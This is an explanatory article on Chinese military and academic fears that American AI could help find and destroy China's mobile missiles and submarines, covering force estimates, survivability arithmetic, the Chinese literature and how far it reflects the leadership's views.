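# Chinese Fears That AI Could Undermine China's Nuclear Second Strike

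## What is a nuclear second strike, and why has China worried about its own?

A nuclear second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive an enemy's first attack. If a country can reliably retaliate, an enemy has little to gain from attacking it first, however large the enemy's arsenal. Leaders without that assurance have to consider that, in a serious enough crisis, an enemy might try to destroy their nuclear weapons before they can use them. Chinese leaders have faced that possibility, to varying degrees, since China's first nuclear test in 1964.

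Chinese military researchers now fear that American artificial intelligence (AI) could make China's nuclear missiles easier for the United States to find and strike. The New York Times found this fear in a review of more than 100 Chinese studies, according to Stanciuc's *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (2026). The fear is recent, but Chinese strategists have worked on the underlying problem for decades.

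### The basic terms

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them rather than its cities. Its usual purpose is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons can do by destroying them before launch or intercepting them in flight. The two methods complement each other, because a first strike leaves fewer missiles to intercept. Damage limitation can look prudent to the country pursuing it, but its rival can see it as preparation to attack without suffering retaliation.

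Mutual vulnerability means that each side can inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, no matter what the other does first. The Chinese have noticed that Washington has not accepted that the United States and China are mutually vulnerable.

Since 1964, China's declared policy has been never to use nuclear weapons first, a position known as no first use. A Chinese white paper of late 2025 repeated that the promise holds "at any time and under any circumstances". Some American officials doubt it. The Pentagon assessed in 2024 that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the Federation of American Scientists' regular survey of the arsenal, finds little evidence that the government has departed from the policy. Taken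 at face value, the policy makes China's deterrent depend almost entirely on weapons that can survive an attack, because China cannot partly make up for vulnerable missiles by threatening to fire them first.

### A small force that survived by hiding

China's nuclear force was remarkably small for its first three decades. Zhou Enlai, then premier, said in 1957 that the force "should not be large", and Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador a year later that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, traces how China's targets changed with its leaders' view of who their main enemy was. After Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border in 1969, that enemy was the Soviet Union. In the 1980s Beijing judged that it could strike back at Soviet cities, and it then stopped expanding its force and producing fissile material, the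 plutonium and enriched uranium that warheads need. It still had almost no ability to strike back at the United States, by then a quasi-ally.

Fravel and Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, estimate that China had perhaps 75 warheads ten years after its first nuclear test and at most 151 in 1985. Crews kept most of the missiles in caves. To fire one, they had to roll it out, raise it and fill it with liquid fuel, a slow process that left it exposed. China had no missile able to reach Washington until the DF-5 in the early 1980s. It reportedly had four DF-5s a decade later and about twenty by the mid-to-late 1990s, all in fixed silos. Its one ballistic missile submarine (a submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles) made no deterrent patrols before its refit in the mid-1990s. China also had no system to warn of incoming missiles, and its commanders relied mainly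 on radio links that an attacker could have knocked out.

Fravel and Medeiros give two reasons why China accepted this vulnerability. First, Mao and Deng Xiaoping both saw nuclear weapons as tools for deterring nuclear attack and resisting nuclear threats, and they believed a few surviving weapons would be enough for that. Second, after the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution, the armed forces lacked the expertise to work out a nuclear doctrine until the mid-1980s, and nobody in the system was in a position to question the leaders' views.

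At first, China protected this small force by keeping the number of weapons secret, a method the arms control specialist Li Bin calls "quantitative ambiguity" in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. An attacker who had found twenty missiles and planned to destroy them all could not know whether there were thirty. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang uses a related term, "first strike uncertainty", for deterrence that works by leaving the other side unsure of complete success. Wu also points out that a little uncertainty may not be enough to deter an attacker. In 1969 Moscow made nuclear threats against China even though China already had the bomb. On his account, the superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only in the mid-1970s, and China's own leaders were not confident of it until the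 mid-1980s.

Keeping the number of weapons secret protects them less as an adversary gets better at finding them. Li writes that when American detection improved, China turned to mobility on land and at sea. On land, it adopted mobile launchers, vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles and survive by moving and hiding. The new missiles used solid fuel, so crews no longer had to spend a dangerous period fuelling them. China also dispersed launchers in tunnels across large mountainous areas. At sea, it built a second class of ballistic missile submarine, the Type 094. PLA (People's Liberation Army) texts call the underlying principle "close defence", and Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, note that it first stressed concealment and later mobility.

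Cunningham and Fravel call China's nuclear strategy assured retaliation. China would keep the smallest force that could survive a first strike and then do unacceptable damage, at a time and place of its choosing. PLA doctrinal texts describe only one kind of nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack, and planners have organised the force to carry it out in several waves instead of one large salvo. Cunningham and Fravel drew on more than sixty articles from a Chinese military journal, on doctrinal texts and on interviews in Beijing, but they could not interview the officers who plan and operate the missile force.

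China's ability to retaliate has been less certain than the word "assured" suggests. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and ran it for a Soviet attack in 1984 and for American attacks in 2000 and 2010. In each case he found Chinese retaliation "far from assured". He concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. Chinese leaders did not demand certainty in the past, so evidence that AI or another new technology makes retaliation less certain does not by itself show that they would feel unable to deter an attack. The technology would have to push the odds of retaliation below their low standard, or they would have to have raised that standard.

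### The arithmetic of survival

A rough sum shows what is at stake:

retaliating warheads = warheads that can reach the target × share surviving the first strike × share getting through missile defence

In a hypothetical case, a country has 200 warheads that can reach its enemy, 10% of them survive a first strike, and half of the survivors get through the enemy's defences. Then 200 × 10% × 50% = 10 warheads land. If slightly better sensors let the attacker destroy 98% of the force instead of 90%, only 2% survives and 2 warheads land. An increase of less than a tenth in the attacker's success rate therefore cuts the retaliation by four fifths.

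The same percentages are less dangerous for a country with a large force. If it has 2,000 warheads, retaliation falls from 100 warheads to 20, and it is hard to imagine a government that would accept being hit by 20. If it has 200, retaliation falls from 10 warheads to 2, which an attacker might risk in a desperate enough crisis.

The formula also overstates how many of a small force's warheads would get through, because its last two factors are not independent when the defender has a limited number of interceptors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the defender can stop ten warheads. If 20 survive the first strike, ten get through, but if only 4 survive, none do. Li complains about American missile defence for this reason, arguing that a large American first strike would leave so few Chinese weapons that a small number of interceptors could deal with them.

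The average number of warheads that land doesn't show how likely it is that none do. Under the original assumptions, each of the 200 warheads has a 5% chance of landing. If those chances were independent, the probability that none landed would be 0.95 to the power of 200, or about one in 29,000. At 2% survival, each warhead has a 1% chance of landing, and the probability that none land rises to about 13%. An attacker would still be taking a terrible gamble, with about an 87% chance of losing at least one city, but escaping retaliation would be likely enough for a planner to raise in a briefing. The chance that no warheads land may well be higher than 13%, because a method that reveals one hidden launcher could also reveal others that follow the same routines.

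### The force in late 2026

China has never published the size of its arsenal. Kristensen and his colleagues estimate that it has about 620 warheads, up from about 290 in 2019. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s in its 2025 report to Congress and still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The breakdown below groups the entries in the table that accompanies the Federation's estimate, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

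| Part of the force | Launchers | Warheads | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-fuel missiles in new silos (DF-31B) | 320 | 150 | Continental US |
| Liquid-fuel missiles in silos (DF-5) | 23 | 71 | Continental US |
| Road-mobile intercontinental missiles (DF-31A/AG, DF-41) | 132 | 188 | Most or all of the continental US |
| Road-mobile intermediate-range missiles (DF-26) | 300 | 100 | Guam, Northeast Asia, India, much of Russia |
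| Missiles on six Type 094 submarines (JL-3) | 72 | 72 | Northwestern continental US, from northern Chinese waters only |
| Bombers (H-6N) | 20 | 20 | Regional |
| Warheads for launchers not yet in service | – | 19 | – |
| Total | 867 | 620 | |

The first number in the calculation is therefore well below 620. About 409 warheads are assigned to intercontinental missiles, and the figure of 150 for the new silos is the least certain in the table. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of those silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched imagery from several commercial satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, but that does not rule it out. They assigned warheads to the silos partly because they could not otherwise reproduce the Pentagon's total.

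Silos and mobile launchers also survive in different ways. Anyone can find the three silo fields in commercial satellite images, so better sensing adds little to the threat against them. The silos rely on concrete, large numbers, and possibly launching their missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. The 132 mobile intercontinental launchers and the submarines rely on staying hidden.

China is believed to store nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles and to release them only as a crisis deepens. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that perhaps 34 are on launchers in normal times. They consider a surprise attack without a preceding crisis unlikely and expect that China would have time to arm its missiles. They think some retaliation would be impossible to prevent, even for a large nuclear power, because China's launchers are scattered through mountain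 tunnels. That judgement is much more confident than Wu's, but it concerns a later and larger force. It also addresses only whether missiles would survive an attack, while deterrence ultimately depends on warheads reaching their targets.

Russia and the United States still have far larger arsenals than China. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), whose online version now carries estimates for 2026, puts Russia's military stockpile at 4,400 warheads and the United States' at 3,700. Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement bring the totals to 5,420 and 5,042. The United States has about 1,670 strategic warheads deployed on missiles and at bomber bases. Even the Pentagon's projection for 2030 would leave China with well under a third of today's American stockpile.

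### Missile defence and conventional strike

Chinese strategists worried about American non-nuclear weapons long before anybody in Beijing wrote about AI. Li describes "non-nuclear factors", including missile defence and cyber operations, that affect whether nuclear deterrence holds.

Missile defence has alarmed Chinese experts most. In the 1980s they worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield with weapons in space. In the late 1990s the United States turned to interceptors on land and at sea, and they began to study how these could affect China's force of a few dozen missiles. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, predicted that once the United States deployed a new interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIA, missiles fired from China or its coastal waters would have to pass three layers of interception.

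American officials have long said that the homeland missile defence system is defensive and not directed at China. Chinese analysts interviewed for Cunningham and Fravel's study did not believe them. They thought US deployments in East Asia far exceeded what North Korea's missiles called for, and they worried about radars that could help tell real warheads from decoys. Sceptics of missile defence fairly point out that this remains very hard. Wu (2015) acknowledged this argument but said that China was concerned about the future, because Washington accepts no limits on its defences and even a modest system might be enough against an arsenal as small as China's. Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defence programme, has intensified Chinese objections. Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese analyst whom Li cites, noted that the programme was the first time the United States had publicly aimed its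 strategic defences at peer or near-peer competitors.

Conventional precision strike worried them in another way. In the 2000s the United States began work on Conventional Prompt Global Strike, a programme to hit distant targets quickly and accurately with non-nuclear weapons. If such an attack hit Chinese nuclear missiles, Beijing would break its promise of no first use by responding with nuclear weapons, but if it held back, it might lose the means to respond later. Some of Cunningham and Fravel's interviewees said that the government had decided what it would do but would not reveal the decision, to keep the Americans guessing.

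Chinese experts disagreed about how serious this danger was. A minority thought that a fast non-nuclear option might tempt an American president to gamble that China would not reply with nuclear weapons. Most doubted that conventional weapons could disarm China. Sun Xiangli, a leading Chinese arms control expert, argued that forces built to withstand a nuclear attack could more easily withstand a conventional one. Other analysts said that the speed and accuracy of American weapons did not determine China's safety, because the United States lacked the intelligence to locate mobile and concealed missiles.

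That reassurance depended on the state of American sensing around 2014. A decade later, Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, examined three American programmes that could weaken Chinese retaliation if they succeeded: missile defence, anti-submarine warfare, and a system for tracking moving ground targets from space. The last two are ways of finding targets.

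## What do Chinese writers say AI could do to China's nuclear forces?

By 2018, Chinese experts were discussing whether AI could deprive a country of its second strike, extending an older worry about conventional weapons. That March, Zhang Yan, a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University, wrote in the journal *Military History* that precise long-range conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. A year later, an analyst in the *Journal of International Security Studies* argued that American progress in detecting, tracking and attacking missiles was weakening mutual vulnerability. Alex Lewis Richter cites both in a survey of the Chinese debate for Jamestown, an American research foundation. Chinese sceptics had answered such arguments by saying that the United States could not find the missiles, but AI threatened to make finding them possible.

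### How the fear took shape

In September 2018, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and a Beijing think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, held a workshop in Beijing on AI and nuclear risk. Saalman (2019) edited the resulting essays, published as *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. In her introduction, she described a concern that AI might improve reconnaissance, speed and precision so much that a second-strike capability became obsolete. She also reported a more hopeful view among the contributors, who tended to see AI as an equaliser that a weaker state could use to strengthen its own forces. One contributor, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, listed several ways AI could affect stability in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, ranging from direct improvements to nuclear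 weapons to the anxiety that AI causes in governments.

In 2019 Luo Yi published a two-page article, "Artificial intelligence technology may exacerbate the risk of nuclear war", in the magazine *World Affairs*. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites it and a 2020 article in the journal *Cruise Missiles* for three related dangers. AI could help weapons search for, track and hit an adversary's nuclear systems, it could shorten the time for decisions, and it could invite attacks on command and control.

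Some writers focused more on how AI would change leaders' behaviour. In *智能武器* ("Intelligent Weapons"), Huang Zhong (2020), a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, argued that a country ahead in AI would become more willing to use or threaten to use strategic nuclear weapons to gain an overall advantage. Huang also argued that a country losing an AI-driven war might turn to tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative locally.

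Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have written about the subject repeatedly. In a September 2019 text, the centre argued that AI could strengthen counterforce by detecting targets, sorting data and speeding up decisions. Zhu Rongsheng (2021), a researcher there, examined how China and the United States could jointly manage military AI in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*. He put the Pentagon's investment in AI at about $600 million in the 2016 financial year and $927 million in 2020, spread over more than 600 projects. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023), including Zhu's colleague Chen Qi, later reviewed the international debate over military AI and stability in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理*. They concluded that no single proposal for governing the technology was likely to prevail soon.

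Chinese writers who had begun with what AI in general might do to nuclear stability increasingly studied what the United States was doing with it. Zhang Dongdong's 2022 article in *Global Review* was about global strategic stability. Yuan cites it when discussing the "black box" problem, in which neither side in a crisis could work out why the other's AI had reached a conclusion or what it might do next. In 2024, Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao of Shanghai International Studies University published a study of American military strategy in the same journal, *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*. They argued that AI would make nuclear deterrence less useful because the technology is hard to trace and spreads easily. Yang Nan's 2025 article in *Contemporary International Relations* examined the American "AI armament posture" and its strategic impact.

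### Ding and Jiang's account

The fullest single statement of the fear is a Chinese article in the March/April 2025 issue of *Global Review*, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (English title *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*). It is by Ding Yi, an assistant researcher at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University. They divide strategic stability into crisis stability, which is high when neither side gains much by striking first, and arms race stability, which is high when one side's build-up doesn't provoke the other into building more.

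They first argue that AI is spreading from America's conventional forces into its nuclear ones, and trace this through the stages of a military operation. In the first stage, observation, machine learning could search large volumes of data to identify nuclear facilities and missile silos, detect unusual activity, and help predict where launchers will go. They say the United States uses stealthy RQ-170 drones to drop hidden sensors, and that a system for combining intelligence turns the sensor data into pictures of mobile missile sites and patrol patterns. They also cite a news report that the American military was using AI to predict nuclear missile launches.

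Ding and Jiang took these examples from American publications of 2015 and 2018, so neither involves the AI of the mid-2020s. They also cite a University of Missouri project that trained a neural network to find suspected Chinese air defence missile sites in satellite images. These were prepared sites, which are easier to find than a vehicle that moves and hides. The article does not test whether sensing has since become good enough to find such vehicles.

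For the decision stage, they point to the American Global Information Dominance Experiments. These exercises used AI to combine data and, the writers say, to predict the movements of submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads. For the action stage, they list improvements to weapons. They note that the new B-21 bomber is designed to fly with or without a crew, and they do not rule out an uncrewed nuclear strike.

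Ding and Jiang then ask how these developments affect the incentive to strike first. They see three changes working together: American nuclear weapons and the aircraft that carry them become more effective, China's missile bases and ballistic missile submarines become easier to find and destroy, and American missile defences improve. In the earlier calculation of retaliating warheads, the last two changes multiply each other's effect. But they do not estimate the size of these effects or calculate how many Chinese warheads would remain.

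Ding and Jiang's evidence on missile defence is mixed. The US Missile Defense Agency was working on machine learning for testing, for command and control, and for detecting and telling apart incoming objects. The last matters most to China, because its missiles may depend on decoys to get through. Their example of a working system is Pathfinder, which analyses data from North American warning sensors. It had shown that it could detect and track small drones, which is far short of picking out a warhead among decoys in space.

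Ding and Jiang also doubt that human judgement will do much to keep a crisis stable. Washington promises to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve any use of nuclear weapons. But they argue that a commander under extreme time pressure will rely on a system that seems calm and fast, and that people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it. They cite Israeli operators of Lavender, an AI system for selecting targets in Gaza, who said they did little more than approve its choices.

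They argue that such reliance is dangerous because AI is poorly suited to nuclear decisions. A model would have very little data from which to learn what a nuclear crisis looks like. Some facilities serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a model might misread the purpose of an attack on them. An enemy could feed it false radar signals. American developers might also build their expectation of Chinese hostility into the system, which would make aggressive recommendations more likely.

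Ding and Jiang fear that American AI will be able to find Chinese missiles but will misjudge Chinese intentions. Both could be true, because developers can test a vehicle-recognition system against many real images, but they have no record of past nuclear wars with which to test a system for judging whether one is about to begin.

The article then predicts how China will respond. Ding and Jiang describe two kinds of countermeasure:

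- **Making retaliation harder to prevent.** China would improve the mobility and concealment of its nuclear forces and their ability to get through defences. They name the DF-41, which can carry several warheads aimed at different targets, and the DF-17, which carries a manoeuvring hypersonic glider. The Chinese news report they cite for the DF-17 calls it a conventional missile.
- **Weakening the American systems that threaten it.** China would develop ways to disrupt American surveillance, command and communications, and nuclear strike capability. They report Chinese progress in anti-submarine warfare, drones, electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

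They present these measures as forced on China, but the second group of measures could alarm Washington just as American AI alarms Beijing. Anti-submarine warfare is the clearest example, because the United States keeps much of its second-strike force at sea. Ding and Jiang accept that this may lead to a spiral. They add that AI makes the spiral harder to stop because private companies control much of the technology and inspectors cannot count software as they count missiles. A military AI system can run on ordinary computing infrastructure, and its owner can change it quickly.

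They advise Beijing to improve China's chips, algorithms, warning sensors and command systems while also pursuing international rules and talks with Washington. They also suggest that China encourage nuclear states to give up launch on warning, since a false alarm could start a war. This is in tension with their call for better early warning, which a country needs to launch on warning. They would presumably answer that better warning gives leaders more time to think, but leaders could also use that time to launch.

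### Cyberattack on nuclear command

Chinese writers on cyberattack question whether crews that survived a first strike would receive an order to fire. In October 2021, analysts from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote in *Information Security and Communications Privacy* that AI-enabled attacks could "paralyse" nuclear weapons systems very quickly. According to Jamestown's survey, they argued that the victim would have little time to detect the attack, issue warnings and establish who was responsible. The pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing control of them would grow, especially in a country that planned to launch on warning.

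An autonomous AI program could search a network for weaknesses, including "zero-day" flaws that the defender doesn't yet know about, far faster than a human team. AI could also let malicious software rewrite its own code to avoid detection. Some Chinese writers also worry that a third country or a terrorist group could use such "smart intrusions" to set nuclear powers against each other. Others point out that Chinese networks would be likely targets in wartime, since the United States tried to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme with cyberattacks under Presidents Bush and Obama.

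Disrupted communications could matter particularly to China because it is thought to keep most of its warheads apart from its missiles. As a crisis deepened, commanders would have to order crews to bring the two together and disperse. An attacker who disrupted communications early enough could leave missiles intact but without warheads. But the attacker could not easily know beforehand whether the disruption would last, and a failed attempt would warn Beijing that something worse might follow.

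AI can also help the defender look for flaws and intruders, so Chinese writers expect a continuing contest between finding weaknesses and repairing them. A 2021 article in the *Journal of Intelligence* recommended backup networks, defences fitted to particular installations, and layouts that are harder for outsiders to map. American and Chinese specialists have since discussed the worry about attribution. Members of one dialogue warned in September 2026 that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to judge whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

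### Drone swarms on land and under the sea

On 20 July 2021 the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned that drone swarms could get through several layers of air defence and carry out a pre-emptive strike on China's nuclear forces. Yuan lists a *PLA Daily* article from that date, "Artificial Intelligence: A Key Variable for Global Strategic Stability", by Xu Lin and two co-authors. The warning included the phrase "unilaterally assured destruction", a reversal of the Cold War's "mutually assured destruction" in which one side could destroy the other without suffering the same in return.

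Chinese writers fear that swarms could attack command facilities, early warning systems and vehicles that carry nuclear missiles. Radars may be the most vulnerable because they are fixed and easily damaged, and losing them could leave China unable to detect incoming missiles when it needed to. Swarms would also raise the same dilemma over no first use as Conventional Prompt Global Strike, because they need no nuclear explosives.

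Chinese writers describe a similar threat at sea, where cheap underwater drones could watch the narrow passages that ballistic missile submarines use to reach their patrol areas, then follow any submarine they found or keep it out of certain waters. In December 2024, an expert from the University of International Relations in Beijing explained in *Theory and Practice of International Relations* why researchers were studying this danger. China has fewer ballistic missile submarines than the United States, and the expert said they perform worse than those of other nuclear powers.

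Chinese writers fear underwater drones but would also like their own navy to have them. The drones would be cheap enough for China to build in large numbers, and the United States relies heavily on its fourteen Ohio-class ballistic missile submarines.

### The New York Times review and the 90-second claim

Chris Buckley, the chief China correspondent of the New York Times, published a review of this literature in the newspaper on 23 November 2026, after also speaking to experts and former American officials. Stanciuc quotes two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institution, as writing that the United States could cut its decision-making process from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

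Deciding in 90 seconds would make American decisions ten to twenty times faster. Speed matters against mobile launchers because information about their location goes out of date. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in half an hour, but less than one in 90 seconds. But an intercontinental missile would still need roughly half an hour to arrive, however fast Washington decided. The possibility of a 90-second decision is also little evidence that Washington would have found enough launchers to be worth attacking.

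The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's article *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026) presents 90 seconds as the time left for decisions in nuclear crises generally, but the sentence Stanciuc quotes is only about the American process. The article adds that Chinese leaders could face a choice between launching on warning and risking the loss of their whole arsenal. A faster American process could well put them in that position. Neither Stanciuc nor Al Bayan explains how the researchers arrived at the figure.

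The claim resembles one in Ding and Jiang's article. They cite a 2020 report in an American aviation magazine about a Carnegie Mellon University team that used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Numbers like these probably measure how quickly software can process data and offer options. A president deciding whether to start a nuclear war would also have to consult people, weigh the consequences and believe what the software reported. The number is better evidence of what the two researchers fear than of how an American president would behave.

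The experts Buckley consulted broadly agreed that the concern is real. Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, said Beijing sees AI making it much harder for its missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote to the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing. Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, said America's lead in advanced chips adds to the worry. It is unclear how far such studies reveal the views of China's leaders.

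### Chinese doubts

Several Chinese scholars think their colleagues exaggerate the threat. The most detailed objections Jamestown found appeared in the *Journal of International Studies* in 2020. One is that conventionally armed drones are poor weapons against hardened silos and have less range than ballistic missiles. Another is that drones would have to search mountain caves, other remote places and vast areas of ocean to find mobile launchers and submarines. A third is that no country could deploy enough underwater drones to cover the area where a submarine might hide.

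The article in question is probably one that Jia Zifang, of China Foreign Affairs University, and Wang Dong, of Peking University, published in that journal the same year. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), a study of how AI changes the form of war, they treated current AI as a tool that processes data according to clear rules. They expected it to make individual weapons more capable, connect them in more flexible networks and speed up combat. But they concluded that these changes would strengthen conventional deterrence between great powers without affecting strategic stability that rests on nuclear deterrence. Overall, they thought AI would help preserve a fragile strategic balance.

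These objections are strong against a drone swarm that hunts and destroys the whole Chinese force by itself, but weaker if satellites and other sensors find the launchers and missiles destroy them. A swarm could then do a smaller job, such as disabling radars or communications, which would not require breaking open silos or searching mountain ranges. The objections also date from 2020, when AI was far less capable. Better AI does not change the distances or the rock involved, but the argument about how much data software can usefully search needs updating.

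Other Chinese writers think AI could make a crisis less dangerous by improving a country's warning of attack. Commanders may receive more information than they can absorb, and AI could filter it, help separate real alarms from false ones and so give leaders more time. Ding and Jiang make a similar case for improving China's own warning and command systems, though they regard American military AI as destabilising.

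A government that can see its rival's missiles sitting idle has less reason to fear a sudden attack, so the argument might extend to reconnaissance in general. But a sensor that shows that a missile is idle may also show where it is, which could frighten the rival, particularly if its forces survive by hiding. The Chinese writers who expect AI to steady a crisis are mostly thinking of China's ability to see an attack coming, so they can still fear American surveillance of Chinese launchers. In July 2026, *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), from Tsinghua's CISS, still treated it as an open question whether AI would strengthen stability or add to the risk of miscalculation.

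Some Chinese writers also question whether militaries can trust AI at all. Buckley's review included a 2026 study from two Chinese military institutes. According to Al Bayan, the study warned that hasty reliance on AI could endanger command and control by magnifying false data in a crisis. The 2021 *PLA Daily* warning about swarms also described how an adversary could mislead a model by working out what information it relies on, then hiding or displaying that information.

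Chinese authors usually raise this problem as a reason for caution about AI in nuclear command, but it is also relevant to their fear of American sensing. If a few decoys or a change in routine can fool a model, China could use them to protect its launchers. American planners would then have to worry about false targets as well as missed ones.

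## How well do these writings show what China's leaders think?

Most of the writers in this debate are university scholars or researchers at military institutes. None of them decides how many missiles China builds or when it would fire them. Their work is good evidence that Chinese specialists worry about AI, but weaker evidence of what Xi Jinping and the generals who advise him think. Kristensen and colleagues note that the Chinese state releases little data on its nuclear forces and tightly controls what officials say about them. Foreign analysts therefore rely heavily on writers further from power, and need a way to judge how close each one is to the leadership.

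### A ranking of Chinese sources

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, divided Chinese media into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative sources, a scheme behind the visual guide in The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). Michael Swaine used the same three levels in a Hoover Institution survey to separate official views from unofficial ones. A similar ranking for nuclear weapons and AI, starting closest to the leadership, would look roughly like this:

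| Source | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and white papers | Xi's 2012 speech to the missile force; the 2025 arms control white paper | What leaders have ordered, or want others to know |
| PLA textbooks | *Science of Military Strategy* | What senior officers learn and what military institutes advise |
| *PLA Daily* | The 2021 article on drone swarms | What the military's newspaper finds acceptable |
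| Journals of military academies | The 2021 article on AI-enabled cyberattack | What some officers and military researchers think |
| Civilian scholars | Ding and Jiang | The state of expert debate |
| Unofficial dialogues with Americans | Meetings on AI and nuclear command | What participants are willing to tell foreigners |

The last row is the hardest to judge because a retired general in a closed meeting may know more than any scholar who publishes, but outsiders can rarely check what he says.

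Most of the writing on AI and nuclear survivability belongs in the lower rows. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, surveyed official, academic, technical and media sources. She found the detailed worries about AI and retaliation in academic writing, while official texts mostly stated general principles. China's 2017 national AI plan mentioned nuclear matters only briefly, in connection with security at nuclear power facilities.

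### The leadership's own words

The fullest recent official text is the State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. In it, the government wrote that China was improving its "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response", along with the survivability of its nuclear forces. These improvements are consistent with fear of a disarming first strike. But the government didn't specify there what the forces must survive, and some of the wording predates most of the AI debate. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a 2015 white paper had already given priority to early warning and command and control. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, links the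 emphasis on penetration to Golden Dome.

In the white paper's opening survey of threats, the government lists military uses of AI, along with missile defence, outer space and cyberspace, as factors "reshaping the traditional strategic offense-defense dynamic". This comes close to naming AI as a threat to the deterrent, but the government doesn't explain how AI would weaken it. The separate section on military AI covers drone swarms, human control of weapons and international rules, but not the use of AI to find launchers or submarines. The government is much more specific about Golden Dome and forward-deployed American missiles, and objects to both.

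The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), issued six months earlier and published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is more explicit about the danger. In it, the two governments condemned weapons suited to "decapitating and disarming strikes" and described an enemy that would strike first and then use missile defences against a badly weakened retaliation. Chinese nuclear experts have feared this combination of threats for decades. AI appears only in a line calling for more cooperation on its military applications. When Xi and Vladimir Putin met in May 2026, they again condemned Golden Dome, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* (2026). They also pledged closer cooperation on AI, including its military uses, according to the Asia Society.

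Xi has rarely spoken publicly about nuclear weapons in any detail, and even an internal speech can leave his reasons open to dispute. In December 2012, less than three weeks after taking power, he told the commanders of China's missile force to prepare for military intervention by "a powerful enemy". The New York Times obtained an internal summary of the speech and reported, in an article also carried by The Japan Times (2024), that anxiety and ambition had driven his nuclear build-up. Kulacki and Rust of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, later obtained the full text. In *Xi Jinping's Thoughts on China's Nuclear Weapons* (2024), they found demands for loyalty, honesty and combat readiness, including a high level of alert, but no new nuclear strategy.

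In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment does not address whether China's missiles would survive an attack.

None of these texts describes AI-enabled sensing as a threat to China's second strike. They are good evidence that the leadership fears a disarming attack, but they offer little evidence that it thinks AI makes one much more likely. The leadership may still be worried about AI, since a secretive government has little reason to publish how an enemy might find its missiles. The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 shows some of the leadership's military priorities but doesn't explain the fears behind them. It emphasises AI and unmanned systems for the PLA, according to Janes. TASS's *Chinese Army to focus on maintaining global strategic balance* reported that the draft plan also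 called for stronger strategic deterrence.

### Textbooks, newspapers and scholars

PLA textbooks can be franker than white papers because officers write them mainly for other officers. The best known is the *Science of Military Strategy*, which the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University publish in separate versions. The university's 2020 edition is a core text for senior officers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*.

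But foreigners can easily misread the textbooks too. In the 2013 edition, the academy wrote that China "can" launch on warning. In *Chinese Military Strategy*, Kulacki (2017) reports discussing the sentence with some of its authors. They said they meant that launching on warning would be compatible with no first use, and that they expected Chinese readers to know this. They said they were not claiming that China had the necessary technology or announcing a policy. The book was an assessment for the rest of the defence establishment and for political leaders, who were free to ignore its advice.

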